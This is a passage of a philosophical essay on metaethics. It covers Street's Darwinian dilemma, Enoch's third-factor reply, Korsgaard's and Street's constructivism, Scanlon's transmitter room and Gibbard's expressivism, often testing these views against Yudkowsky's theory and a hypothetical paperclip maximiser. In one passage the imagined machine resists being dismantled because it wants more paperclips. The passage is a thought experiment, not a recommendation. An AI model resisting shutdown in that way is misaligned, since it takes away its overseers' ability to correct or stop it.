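| Parents think they should care for their children | They should, and it helped to know it | Parents who thought so looked after their children and left more of them |
| People tend to favour their own group | No good explanation, if favouritism is unjustified | Help went to relatives and to people likely to return it |
| Nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It is not a reason | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful |

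Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better because it explains more, does not need to assume independent moral truths, and shows more clearly why the judgements were useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but failing to notice a non-natural moral truth poses no such physical danger. Artiga (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking relation fail, so realists can resist the dilemma.

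Naturalists have the best chance of defending the tracking account. Boyd thinks it is no accident that humans can recognise many of their own and each other's needs, and it is easy to see how that ability helped people survive. Street replies that even if selection equipped us to notice needs, the same problem arises for our judgement that goodness consists in meeting them, because selection influenced that judgement too.

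A naturalist could avoid the Darwinian dilemma by saying that our attitudes determine which natural facts count as good. Street agrees that this view escapes the dilemma, but she does not count it as realism, because no independent standard would decide between communities with different attitudes. She holds this even if the theorist rigidifies, fixing "good" to whatever our actual attitudes pick out. By her definition, Yudkowsky's theory is therefore antirealist, and the dilemma does not apply to it.

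### Third factors

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists need to explain how anyone could know normative truths. In his later book, he describes the problem as an unexplained correlation between our normative beliefs and the normative truths. On his view, the beliefs do not make the truths true and the truths do not cause the beliefs, so something else should explain why our beliefs are often true, if they are. His solution is a third factor that explains the correlation, just as hot weather explains why ice cream sales and drownings rise together. Enoch suggests that survival and reproductive success are good, and that believing so helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. On this account, selection pushed people towards true beliefs without anyone having to perceive moral truths.

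The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is just the kind of belief Street has called into question. A philosopher among Darwin's bees could argue the same way. She might say that what serves the hive is good, and that killing one's brothers serves the hive. Since selection favoured bees who believed that killing their brothers was good, she would conclude that bees' beliefs about fratricide are largely true. If any species can defend its values like this, the defence gives us no reason to trust ours over theirs.

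Enoch can answer that we cannot defend any basic source of belief without relying on it. For example, we check our eyesight by looking at things. But we can learn about fires by sight because fires affect our eyes, and we would usually see something else if there were no fire. Björnsson and Francén Olinder object that, on Enoch's view, the explanation of why we find a moral judgement plausible is the same whether or not the judgement is true. For comparison, we cannot learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20°C, even on a day when its reading is correct.

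Realists often reply that basic moral truths could not have been different. A thermometer stuck at 20°C would never be wrong if the temperature had to be 20°C. Similarly, our moral beliefs would be reliable if they happened to be the right ones. But the bees have different moral beliefs, which are just as fixed, and the reply does not help us tell whose are correct.

A more modest defence is that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one horn of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other if it is false. This may be right, but those earlier doubts were already serious.

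If Enoch's reply works, it gives realists some reason to expect value to resemble what humans already care about, because it assumes that some familiar human values are correct. Other realists have used evolution to reach the opposite conclusion.

### Sparing impartial benevolence

In a 2012 article on Sidgwick, the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary debunking undermines some moral intuitions but not others. They use it to resolve Sidgwick's dualism, in which reason supports both egoism and universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, so they think we should distrust those intuitions. It does not explain universal benevolence, because a creature that cared as much about strangers' children as its own would probably leave fewer descendants. They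 think we reached the principle through reason, which evolved because it was useful but also lets us discover truths that don't help us survive, such as those of higher mathematics.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose three tests for an intuition. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should independently agree with it, and it should not be plausibly explained as the product of evolution or some other process unconnected with truth. Street's examples of widespread judgements, such as the duty to return favours and the special duty to one's own children, all fail the third test. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, most of the complexity in human values is evidence about our ancestors and not about what is good. A short principle that applies to every rational being would pass the tests, and it would favour maximising the total good.

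The philosopher Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that this argument defeats itself. Universal benevolence is a principle about whose good counts, not about what is good, so to apply it we must add something like the claim that suffering is bad. But evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains parental love, since animals indifferent to pain would not pull away from things that injure them. If this explanation discredits the belief, benevolence has nothing left to promote, but if we may keep the belief despite its origin, we may also be able to keep our special duties to our children.

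A utilitarian can answer that we do not need to trust an intuition about suffering, because anyone in pain is directly aware that it is bad. This is more plausible than the claim that we are directly aware of duties to our children. But Street also rejects a realist understanding of the badness of pain. And the utilitarian needs a further claim, that a stranger's pain gives us a reason to act. We do not learn this from being in pain, even if we learn that our own pain is bad for us.

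Kahane had argued more generally in 2011 that people who use evolution to discredit particular moral views usually assume that there are objective moral truths. On that assumption, Street's argument threatens all our values, including the ones they want to keep. De Lazari-Radek and Singer must therefore show that reason can reach moral truths without relying on evaluative judgements that selection has influenced. The comparison with mathematics makes this seem possible, but it does not show that reason actually reaches moral truths in this way.

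### Error theory

Error theorists accept the non-naturalists' account of what moral claims mean but think that nothing makes those claims true. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral judgements are meant to have objective authority over everybody, whatever they want. He gave two reasons to think that nothing has such authority. The first is that moral codes vary, and differences in ways of life explain this better than differences in how well people perceive objective values. The second is the argument from queerness: facts that by themselves required anyone who knew them to act in certain ways would be utterly unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them.

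Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), compares moral wrongness to the Polynesian idea of *tapu*. To call something *tapu* is partly to say that it carries an uncleanness that can spread by contact. Since there is no such uncleanness, nothing is *tapu*, even though people may have had good reasons to avoid many of the things they called *tapu*. Joyce thinks that moral wrongness similarly involves reasons that apply to people whatever their desires, and that there are no such reasons.

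Joyce later used evolution against morality too, but he recognised that evolution alone does not support error theory. Suppose you learn that somebody slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. You should stop trusting that belief until you find other evidence, but you should not conclude that he won. The Darwinian dilemma can likewise show at most that our moral beliefs are unjustified. An error theorist needs an argument like Mackie's to show that they are untrue.

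According to error theory, nothing is good, so goodness is neither simple nor complex, and there is no quantity that anyone ought to maximise. It also implies that the paperclip maximiser does not overlook any reasons of Parfit's kind, because none exist. The claim that human wants are complex is about psychology, so error theory does not affect it. An error theorist who wants a machine to look after the people she loves has the same difficulty as everyone else in describing what she wants.

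Boyd would reject Mackie's first step, that moral judgements imply an authority over every possible agent. If "good" refers to a cluster of human goods, moral judgements imply no such authority, and its absence does not make them untrue. Non-naturalists accept the first step but can reply that Mackie's argument also applies to reasons for belief. If all reasons depend on desire, the evidence for error theory gives no reason to believe it to someone who has no desire to believe what is true. An error theorist can accept this and still think the theory is true, but she cannot say that everyone who has seen the evidence ought to agree with her.

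## What constructivists can say about the three claims

Constructivists agree with error theorists that no moral facts exist independently of agents, but they think some moral claims are true from the standpoint of an agent who has to choose. On this view, whether values are complex, specific to humans, and something morality can optimise depends on whose standpoint is taken and what that agent already accepts.

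John Rawls applied constructivism only to justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, he held that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. A citizen who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't tailor the rules to suit herself. But the procedure assumes that citizens are free and equal, so someone who thinks that nobles should rule over peasants has no reason to accept its results.

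T. M. Scanlon extends the method to right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), an act is wrong on his test if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, supposing that everyone is free, well informed and looking for rules to agree on. To apply this test, we must already know which reasons for rejecting a principle are good. Scanlon does not try to construct those reasons, because he thinks facts about reasons are basic and that any procedure for generating them would have to assume some of them.

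More ambitious constructivists try to account for all reasons, including a person's reason to look after her own teeth. They begin with what is involved in choosing or valuing anything. They can't begin with the equality of citizens, because they would have to explain why anyone should care about it. Kantians think that choosing or valuing anything commits every agent to morality, while Humeans think it commits each agent only to whatever her own values imply.

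### From acting for reasons to valuing humanity

The leading Kantian argument, from Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), starts from a difference between people and other animals. An animal wants something and goes after it, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Suppose a nurse at the end of a long night wants to go home before her replacement arrives. Once she steps back from the desire, she needs to decide whether it is a reason to leave. For Korsgaard, calling it a reason means that it survives such reflection.

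To decide, the nurse needs a principle. If somebody else handed her one, she could ask why she should follow it, so she has to adopt it herself. Korsgaard takes this to be the point of Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims that we could will to be laws. (A maxim is a rule that connects an act with a purpose, such as "I will leave early, because I am tired".) Korsgaard admits that this establishes little, since the nurse's law could be to follow whatever desire she has at the moment, or to serve her own lifelong interests. The moral law is more demanding because it allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as shared rules for cooperating with all the others.

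The agent's practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", selects one of these laws. The nurse values herself as a nurse, and nurses don't abandon their patients. She may also be a mother and a Catholic, and each identity gives her further obligations. But she could have had other identities, and some identities are bad, such as that of a loyal mafia member, who also values himself under a description that requires certain actions of him.

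Korsgaard therefore asks why anyone needs a practical identity. She answers that a reflective creature cannot act without reasons, and cannot have reasons without some conception of herself that matters to her. The nurse has this need because she is human, not because of her profession. Korsgaard argues that if the nurse takes any of her reasons seriously, she must also value her humanity, since all her reasons come from it.

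"Humanity" here means the capacity to reflect and to choose for reasons, not membership of our species. If the argument works, it therefore also applies to intelligent aliens. Korsgaard expects alien scientists to share our most general concepts of right and good, because to become scientists they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe. Their particular answers might still differ from ours.

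Critics reply that the source of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but that does not make illness valuable. Korsgaard restates the point in the later *Valuing Our Humanity*, arguing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. This version avoids the comparison with medicine, since nobody pursues things because they are good for an illness. But the nurse could pursue what is good for her simply because she wants it, without thinking it good absolutely.

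### From my humanity to yours

Even if the nurse must value her own humanity, it doesn't obviously follow that she must value her patient's. Korsgaard accepts the usual objection to arguing for this from consistency, which is that the nurse must admit that her patient's humanity gives him reasons, as hers gives her reasons, but need not share his. Two chess players can each recognise that the other has a reason to win without having any reason to help.

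Korsgaard answers that reasons are shared rather than private, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If I name a sensation "S" and identify it only by my inclination to say "S", I can never use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons also require the possibility of error, and that people share them as they share meanings. When a student asks to talk and a busy teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to reason their way to one decision together, rather than consult their own separate reasons and announce the results. And if someone calls your name in the street, you can't walk on as before, because you now have to ignore him to do so.

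The comparison with language proves less than this. Korsgaard acknowledges that Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language if other people could in principle understand it. A parallel argument would allow personal reasons that other people could in principle understand. In chess, I understand my opponent's reason to capture my queen, but it gives me no reason to let him. The difficulty of ignoring someone who calls us may also be only a fact about human psychology, an objection Korsgaard imagines an egoist making.

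Her best reply uses an argument of Thomas Nagel's. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would resent it as well as dislike it, which means you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. But you would think this because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too.

This argument is persuasive to human beings, but it relies on their resentment. If someone began to dismantle a paperclip maximiser, the machine would resist because it expected fewer paperclips, and it need not think anyone owed it better treatment. It could understand the stranger's question and truthfully answer that it would resent nothing. The argument may therefore bind every creature that makes claims on others, which would include many possible aliens but not every possible agent.

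Onora O'Neill's version of Kantian constructivism avoids this step by starting with agents who depend on one another and whose actions are not coordinated in advance. Such agents can reason together only on principles that all of them could follow. This rules out principles of harming, coercing or deceiving, because acting on them destroys or undermines the agency of some of those involved. The argument would apply to aliens who live among equals, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a machine so powerful that it needed nobody's cooperation.

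### Shmagency

Korsgaard treats the principles of practical reason as constitutive of agency, much as giving shelter is constitutive of being a house. Someone who acts on an unjust maxim is defective as an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is defective as a house. This explains how a person can break a rule that helps make her an agent. She is trying to act well but doing it badly.

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects that nobody has to care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks the features that are supposed to constitute agency. If a Kantian tells a hired killer that he is failing as an agent, the killer can say that he is content to be a shmagent. Similarly, the rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but they give someone who would rather play a different game no reason to obey them.

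Constitutivists, who base norms on the nature of agency, reply that people can give up chess but not agency. Anyone who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is something agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be one. This seems right in principle, since a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had a good reason to become a mother.

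But these replies protect morality only if the kind of agency that nobody can give up is also the kind that requires valuing humanity. A paperclip maximiser compares plans and carries them out. If this is enough to make it an agent, agency does not require valuing humanity. If agency also requires asking whether one's goals are worth pursuing, the machine may not be an agent, but it could still fill the galaxy with paperclips. Korsgaard could accept the second description and say that moral reasons do not apply to the machine, just as they do not to a crocodile. Her conclusion would still cover every being that can question its own goals, which is all Kant claimed.

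### Reasons that depend on the valuer

Sharon Street, whose Darwinian dilemma challenges realists, agrees with Korsgaard that there are no reasons apart from the standpoint of a valuing agent, but she thinks the attempt to derive morality from that standpoint fails. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that this practical standpoint defines constructivism, not the use of a procedure such as Rawls's. In a passage that Schwartz and Velasco quote, she holds that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view".

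Suppose Ann wants to keep accurate accounts but is bad at arithmetic. Her values and the facts about her give her a reason to buy a calculator, even if she wrongly believes that she is good at arithmetic. Street's view therefore does not make people infallible about their reasons. Schwartz and Velasco argue that a claim like this one follows neither from Ann's own point of view nor from that of agents in general, so the definition may need repair. But the main idea is that Ann's reasons depend on her values, and that someone with different values would have different reasons.

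The standard test case is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors of reasoning. Korsgaard would say that he is mistaken by his own standards, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. Street accepts that he is making no mistake and that he has reason to torture people.

This is less shocking than it sounds, because the imaginary Caligula is stranger than any human being we know of, and everybody else has excellent reasons, based on their own values, to stop him. The real Caligula presumably wanted many other things, such as admiration and safety, which may have given him reasons to be less cruel. Street compares moral commitment to love, which can be compelling although it is contingent. A man who realises that he would never have met his wife if he had caught an earlier train does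 not love her any less. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move us differs from its authority, since a person can be strongly moved by a love that she thinks she should resist. Street can answer that such a person has other values that count against the love, and that its authority depends on how all her values fit together.

The constructivist still has to deny that the victim's agony is itself a reason for Caligula to stop. Many people will find that incredible, and comparing morality to love does not make it easier to accept. The comparison explains why we can keep our own values after learning that they are contingent, but the victim objects to Caligula's values.

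Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays raises the same problem without a second person. On Monday, he would rather schedule an agonising operation for Tuesday than have a slight headache on Wednesday. Street argued that such a man may not be irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. If his preferences change at midnight and he regrets his choice on Tuesday, the stages of his life are effectively at war. The man on Monday arranges agony for the man on Tuesday, much as Caligula arranges it for strangers.

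Parfit stipulated that the man cares about his experiences in the normal way while Tuesday lasts. If he didn't mind even while the surgeon was cutting, he might have nothing bad to avoid, since Korsgaard thinks that the painfulness of pain lies in our inclination to fight certain sensations. Parfit's version is harder because the man's Monday and Tuesday selves conflict, and Street has to say that on Monday he has no reason to spare himself. She can suggest that we find this hard to believe because none of us is like him and we can't help attributing our own concern for Tuesdays to him. That may be so, but we would also find it hard to believe if tomorrow's agony really gave everyone a reason today to avoid it.

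Street has since explored whether every agent might have reason to accept some kind of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she draws on Buddhism to suggest that all agents face the problem of attachment and loss. They might solve it by identifying with bare awareness, which is not vulnerable to loss, and so come to an ethics of compassion. A paperclip maximiser can lose paperclips, but it would have no obvious reason to see detachment from them as a solution, since it would probably make fewer paperclips if it were detached.

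### Street and Yudkowsky

Street and Yudkowsky both think that value depends on minds that could have been different, and that an intelligent being could pursue monstrous ends without making an error about facts or logic. They disagree about whether value depends on the agent's mind or the speaker's.

| Question | Street on reasons | Yudkowsky on "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values set the standard? | The agent's | The speaker's |
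| How can someone get it wrong? | By missing what the agent's values and the facts imply | By misjudging what her own extrapolated volition would be |
| What about the coherent Caligula? | He has reason to torture | It is wrong for him to torture, when we use the word |
| What if a pill made me value murder above all? | I would then have reason to murder | Murder would still be wrong, in my present sense |
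| Do Caligula and I disagree about his torturing people? | Yes, if I deny that he has reason to | Not if his word for "right" names a different standard |

The two theories are less opposed than they look in the table, because one is about reasons and the other is about rightness. Someone could accept both and say that Caligula has every reason to do what is wrong. Korsgaard would find this combination unacceptable because it separates morality from reasons for action, and she wants to explain why morality has authority over the people it applies to. Yudkowsky has already given up the claim that morality has such authority over minds unlike ours.

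Street and Yudkowsky also face different difficulties. Street can say that the question of what Caligula has reason to do has one correct answer, whoever asks it, but that answer is unwelcome. Yudkowsky gives the welcome answer about what is right, but on his theory Caligula can give the opposite answer and it will be just as true.

### How complex a constructed morality would be

Korsgaard's moral law is compatible with the complexity of value, even though it takes one sentence to state and she intends it for all rational beings. People use it to test their maxims, which come from their desires, needs and practical identities, and working out what all rational beings could agree to requires knowing a great deal about them. A programmer who gave a machine only the sentence would leave out most of what it needed, as she would if she told it to do what people want. Many critics also think that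 the categorical imperative has too little content to yield definite obligations, and most Kantians agree that it can't supply a complete system of duties by itself.

Scanlon's test is also brief, but most of its content is in the word "reasonably". He takes facts about reasons as given, so his theory is as complex as those facts.

On Street's view, how complex value is depends entirely on the valuer. Caligula's values are simple because he wants only one thing, and as much of it as possible. A human being's values are presumably far more complex, and may conflict. Whether the other two claims hold also depends on the valuer. Caligula has something to maximise, and his reasons depend on human nature only in that humans can suffer. Ann's reasons may depend on human nature in many ways, and if her values don't rank every option, she has nothing to maximise. Critics of Street add that someone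 whose values conflict might have no reason to choose any of her options.

### Scanlon's transmitter room

Many constructivists deny that morality should maximise some quantity, because of how they think people justify principles to one another. For Kantians, valuing humanity means honouring it in each person, and does not require producing more people. Scanlon makes a more specific objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), using an imagined case. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Waiting will not make his injury worse, but he will be in pain until the match ends.

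Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching. If an hour of shocks is a thousand times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, anyone who adds up the harms must leave Jones where he is once the audience exceeds a thousand. Scanlon's test allows objections to a principle only on behalf of single individuals. Jones has a strong objection to a principle that lets the station wait, while each viewer has only a weak objection to one that requires a rescue. No individual suffers all the viewers' disappointments together.

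Numbers can still matter when the harms are equal. Scanlon argues that a lifeboat crew who can reach either one drowning person or two should save the two. The second person in the pair could reasonably object to a principle that ignored numbers, because his presence would make no difference to the decision.

But if only the strongest individual objection counts when harms differ, we should spare one person sixty minutes of agony rather than a million people fifty-nine minutes each. A contractualist can avoid this by letting smaller harms add up when they are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one, an option Scanlon considered. Fifty-nine minutes of agony would then be relevant to sixty, but missing some football would not.

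Aggregationists, who think that enough small harms can outweigh a large one, respond with a series of small steps. It seems worse for two people to each suffer four-fifths as much as Jones than for Jones to suffer alone, and worse still for four people to each suffer four-fifths as much as each of those two. After thirty such steps, slightly more than a billion people each suffer about an 800th as much as Jones. If each step makes things worse, and "worse" is transitive, the last situation is worse than the first. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of conclusion in a 2007 essay, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, in which he thought it better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye.

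A contractualist who lets only relevant harms add up can accept every step and still help Jones before the billion. At each step she gives the larger group priority, but she gives Jones priority over the largest group. No utility function can represent this cycle. She can say that her verdicts never came from a ranking of outcomes, and that a morality based on justification to individuals need not provide one. This explains why she has nothing to maximise, but she still has to decide whom to help if all the groups need help at once and she can help only one.

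Alastair Norcross, who also defends the scalar view, points out that we already accept trades of this kind. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think it reasonable to let some die so that everyone else can travel more conveniently. Contractualists can reply that each driver gains from the higher limit, because the time she saves outweighs her small risk of death. But if principles only have to be acceptable in advance, the station's engineers might also accept a tiny risk of an hour under the equipment in return for never having a match interrupted. Jones could then have no complaint about waiting. To keep Scanlon's verdict, a contractualist must say that Jones's objection grows much stronger once we know he is the one trapped, and explain why the people who will die on the roads next year, whom nobody can identify yet, have a weaker one.

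## What expressivists can say about the three claims

Realists, error theorists and most constructivists disagree about what, if anything, could make moral judgements true. Expressivists start instead with the attitude or plan someone has when they judge that something is wrong, and think we can explain why people have such attitudes and plans without mentioning moral facts.

### From Ayer's emotivism to Gibbard's plans

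A. J. Ayer gave an early version, known as emotivism, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He thought someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and adds the equivalent of a tone of horror. On his view, the judgement that stealing is wrong is neither true nor false. This explains Moore's open question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a non-cognitivist can say that you may admit something is pleasant without taking a stand for or against it, so it still makes sense to ask whether it is good. But Ayer's theory left little room for people to say, as they do, that moral claims are true, that whole societies have been mistaken about them, and that one moral claim follows from another.

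Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism keeps Ayer's starting point but tries to justify talking about morality as realists do. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, describes this as expressivism growing up after a rebellious youth. One tool of quasi-realism is a minimal theory of truth, on which "It is true that cruelty is wrong" is just another way of saying that cruelty is wrong. Anyone whose attitudes lead her to say that cruelty is wrong can therefore also say that this is true.

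Allan Gibbard takes moral judgements to express plans, rather than the feelings Ayer thought they expressed. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, holds that thinking about what one ought to do is, roughly, thinking about what to do, and that moral judgements are a special case of this. To think an act wrong is to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others, and to think resentment warranted is something like planning to feel it. Gibbard admits that this sounds artificial, since nobody can choose what to feel. But feelings do respond to judgements about whether they are warranted. If you take a piece of cake that I had hoped to have, I may feel a flash of resentment, which fades when I reflect that you had as much right to the cake as I did.

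### The Frege-Geach problem

In 1965 Peter Geach used a point from the logician Gottlob Frege to show how hard it is for expressivists to explain moral reasoning. The usual example is an argument about lying:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is obviously valid. Someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of lying, but a person can accept the second without disapproving of lying. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean something different in the second premise. The argument would then equivocate, like one that uses "bank" for a place that holds money in one premise and for the side of a river in the next.

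Gibbard's solution is to describe each judgement by what it rules out. He imagines someone with an opinion on every question of fact and a plan for every situation that anyone could be in. Her opinions describe one possible world completely. Gibbard calls her plan a hyperplan, which Landrum defines as a function from situations, each seen from the position of someone in it, to sets of options. Nobody is ever this decided, but any judgement rules out some combinations of world and plan. "It is raining" rules out every combination with a dry world. If we leave out guilt and resentment for simplicity, "Lying is wrong" rules out every combination whose plan permits lying. The second premise rules out plans that forbid lying but permit getting your brother to lie.

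| Plan | Fits premise 1 | Fits premise 2 | Fits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids lying, permits getting your brother to lie | Yes | No | No |
| Permits lying, forbids getting your brother to lie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permits both | No | Yes | No |

Only the first plan fits both premises, and it also fits the conclusion, so anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. Expressivists need worlds as well as plans because people combine factual and moral claims. For example, "If this letter is a lie, sending it is wrong" rules out exactly the combinations of world and plan where the letter is a lie and the plan permits sending it.

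The same method supports a claim that most non-naturalists simply accept, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary respect. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, sets out Gibbard's argument that everybody is committed to this claim because a plan has to pick out acts by their ordinary features, so it cannot permit one act and forbid another exactly like it.

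The solution depends on the idea that plans can be inconsistent. Schroeter and Schroeter explain in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that a person who decides to court someone commits herself to not intending anything inconsistent with the courtship. This is plausible, but it does not fully explain negation. A person who has no view about lying differs from one who thinks that lying is not wrong. In Gibbard's model, the first rules out no plans and the second rules out every plan that forbids lying. It is less clear what attitude the second person has, since she does more than fail to disapprove of lying but need not disapprove of honesty.

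In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider calling her attitude toleration. An expressivist would then have to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of something and also tolerate it. Gibbard answers that to think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative. But a person who has ruled out preferring cigarettes to good health may go on preferring them, so one can still ask why ruling out a preference is inconsistent with having it. Charlow (2013) argues in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem* that Gibbard's form of expressivism does face at least one version of the problem, although another form escapes it.

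Mark Schroeder suggested adding structure to moral attitudes, so that someone who thinks lying is wrong is *for* blaming people for lying, and someone who thinks it is not wrong is *for* not blaming them. The inconsistency is then between blaming and not blaming, so it resembles the inconsistency between believing it is raining and believing it is not.

### Cruelty that everyone approves of

Quasi-realists treat "Cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it" as a moral judgement rather than a claim about how morality is related to minds, so an expressivist can accept it. A person who accepts it disapproves of cruelty in every situation, including those in which people have come to like it. In Gibbard's terms, she plans to avoid cruelty even in the case where she approves of it. Saying that cruelty would be fine if people stopped minding it is also a moral judgement, and a repugnant one.

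Expressivists use attitudes to explain what people are doing when they call cruelty wrong, not to explain what makes it wrong. If asked what makes cruelty wrong, an expressivist should mention the victim's suffering. Lewis, by contrast, holds that our dispositions determine what is valuable, and Yudkowsky holds that a speaker's mind determines what "right" refers to.

The difference is clearest in the murder pill case. A rigidified theory requires us to admit that the pill-takers speak truly when they call murder good. So does indexical relativism, which *Relativism and the Problem of Disagreement* describes as the view that "wrong" has no fixed content, much as "I live in New York" has none until we know who is speaking. An expressivist does not have to admit this, because calling the pill-takers' judgement true would mean agreeing with it, and she disagrees.

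The pill-takers can say the same about us, and an observer who described both groups without taking sides would find only two sets of attitudes. Critics may conclude that morality is relative after all. An expressivist can answer that the observer reaches no moral verdict because he has declined to make a moral judgement. This is fair, but it gives the expressivist no way to show the pill-takers that they have missed something.

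If expressivists can say everything that realists say, the two are hard to tell apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the difference is that quasi-realists deny that moral facts explain anything. This distinguishes Blackburn from Boyd, who treats goodness as a natural property that we can study through its effects. It distinguishes him less well from Enoch, who does not think that normative truths cause our normative beliefs. Blackburn and Enoch differ more clearly over what a moral judgement is. Enoch needs normative truths to explain it, because he thinks it is a belief about them, whereas Blackburn needs only attitudes.

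Street argues that quasi-realists face the Darwinian dilemma too because, like realists, they say that cruelty is wrong whatever we think of it. An expressivist can reply, much as Enoch does, that the habits favoured by natural selection, such as cooperation, are mostly good, but this reply is open to the same objection as Enoch's.

### Disagreeing with bees

Suppose one of Darwin's bees thinks it is her duty to kill her brothers. On Yudkowsky's theory, her word for "duty" names a different standard from ours, so her claim and our denial may both be true. Gibbard can say that we disagree with her. A hyperplan covers every situation, including being a worker bee in a crowded hive. In that situation the bee plans to kill, while a human who thinks the killing is wrong plans not to, and no single plan could include both. This also explains why we would disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth,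 who, like us, use "right" to settle what to do.

Conflict and disagreement in plan can each occur without the other, which answers the possible objection that humans and bees only have a conflict. Two bidders at an auction both want the same painting, yet each can accept that anyone in the other's position should bid too. They have a conflict but don't disagree about what to do. Humans and bees may never compete for anything, but they still disagree about what to do in the hive.

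The dispute therefore does have a subject, which is what to do if one is a bee. Whether this is enough depends on what one expects from a disagreement. Gibbard thinks questions about what to do are intelligible and important even though science cannot answer them, and he accepts that two people could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree morally. Schroeder makes a similar point in *Convergence in Plan* (2018), writing that people who deny that it is wrong to torture for fun "aren't linguistically mistaken – they are evil". But a realist wants the bee's mistake to be more than a failure to reach the answer we prefer. And since no human will ever be a bee, it is not obvious why we need a plan for being one. Among humans, discussing plans for one another's situations helps people live together, but that reason is weaker when the other species lives far away.

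Gibbard also distinguishes moral oughts from oughts in general. If a paperclip maximiser has plans in the relevant sense, it disagrees with us about whether to spare a village. But it need not have anything like guilt or resentment, and without them it would have no view about whether destroying the village is morally wrong. Arbital's claim that the machine never considers what is right would then be correct if "right" means morally right, but incorrect if it means what to do.

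### Whether I could be fundamentally mistaken

People think they might be wrong about morality, and expressivists need to explain this without appealing to a moral reality that people might have misperceived. Expressivists usually say that when I worry that I am wrong about eating meat, I am worrying that I would change my mind if I improved, perhaps by learning more or becoming more sympathetic.

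Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this account explains most moral errors but not the deepest ones. On this account, one of my convictions is mistaken only if some change that I would count as an improvement would make me give it up. If a conviction would survive every such change, it seems that I cannot be mistaken in holding it. My neighbour may also have a conviction that would survive everything *she* would count as an improvement, but I judge her by my own standards, so I can still think her wrong. Quasi-realism therefore seems to let me think that others are fundamentally mistaken, but not that I am.

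Blackburn replied in 2009 that the changes I would regard as improvements may not really improve me, because my standards of improvement may be part of what is wrong with me. For example, a slaveholder might sincerely admire sympathy but regard any particular increase in his own sympathy for slaves as weakness. His belief in slavery would survive every change he would welcome, and it would still be mistaken. I can suspect I am like him without knowing which of my convictions is mistaken.

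This reply works when a person fails to recognise what her own ideals require. Egan's worry returns for a conviction that would survive even the changes her ideals do require. A realist can say that such a conviction may still be false, but it is harder to see what an expressivist could be doubting. Chappell raised much the same difficulty for Yudkowsky. Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), responds that we can ease the worry by considering what makes smugness a vice. A person can listen to her critics and be slow to condemn them, whatever her theory implies about her deepest convictions. That seems right about smugness, but it does not remove the difference between my case and my neighbour's.

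### Many sentiments and a single principle

Expressivism leaves open how complex value is. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about everything on Frankena's list can use "good" with the same meaning and disagree about what is good. Claiming that goodness itself is complex, rather than that human wants are, means endorsing many values. A person could decline to do that even after learning that she has many desires.

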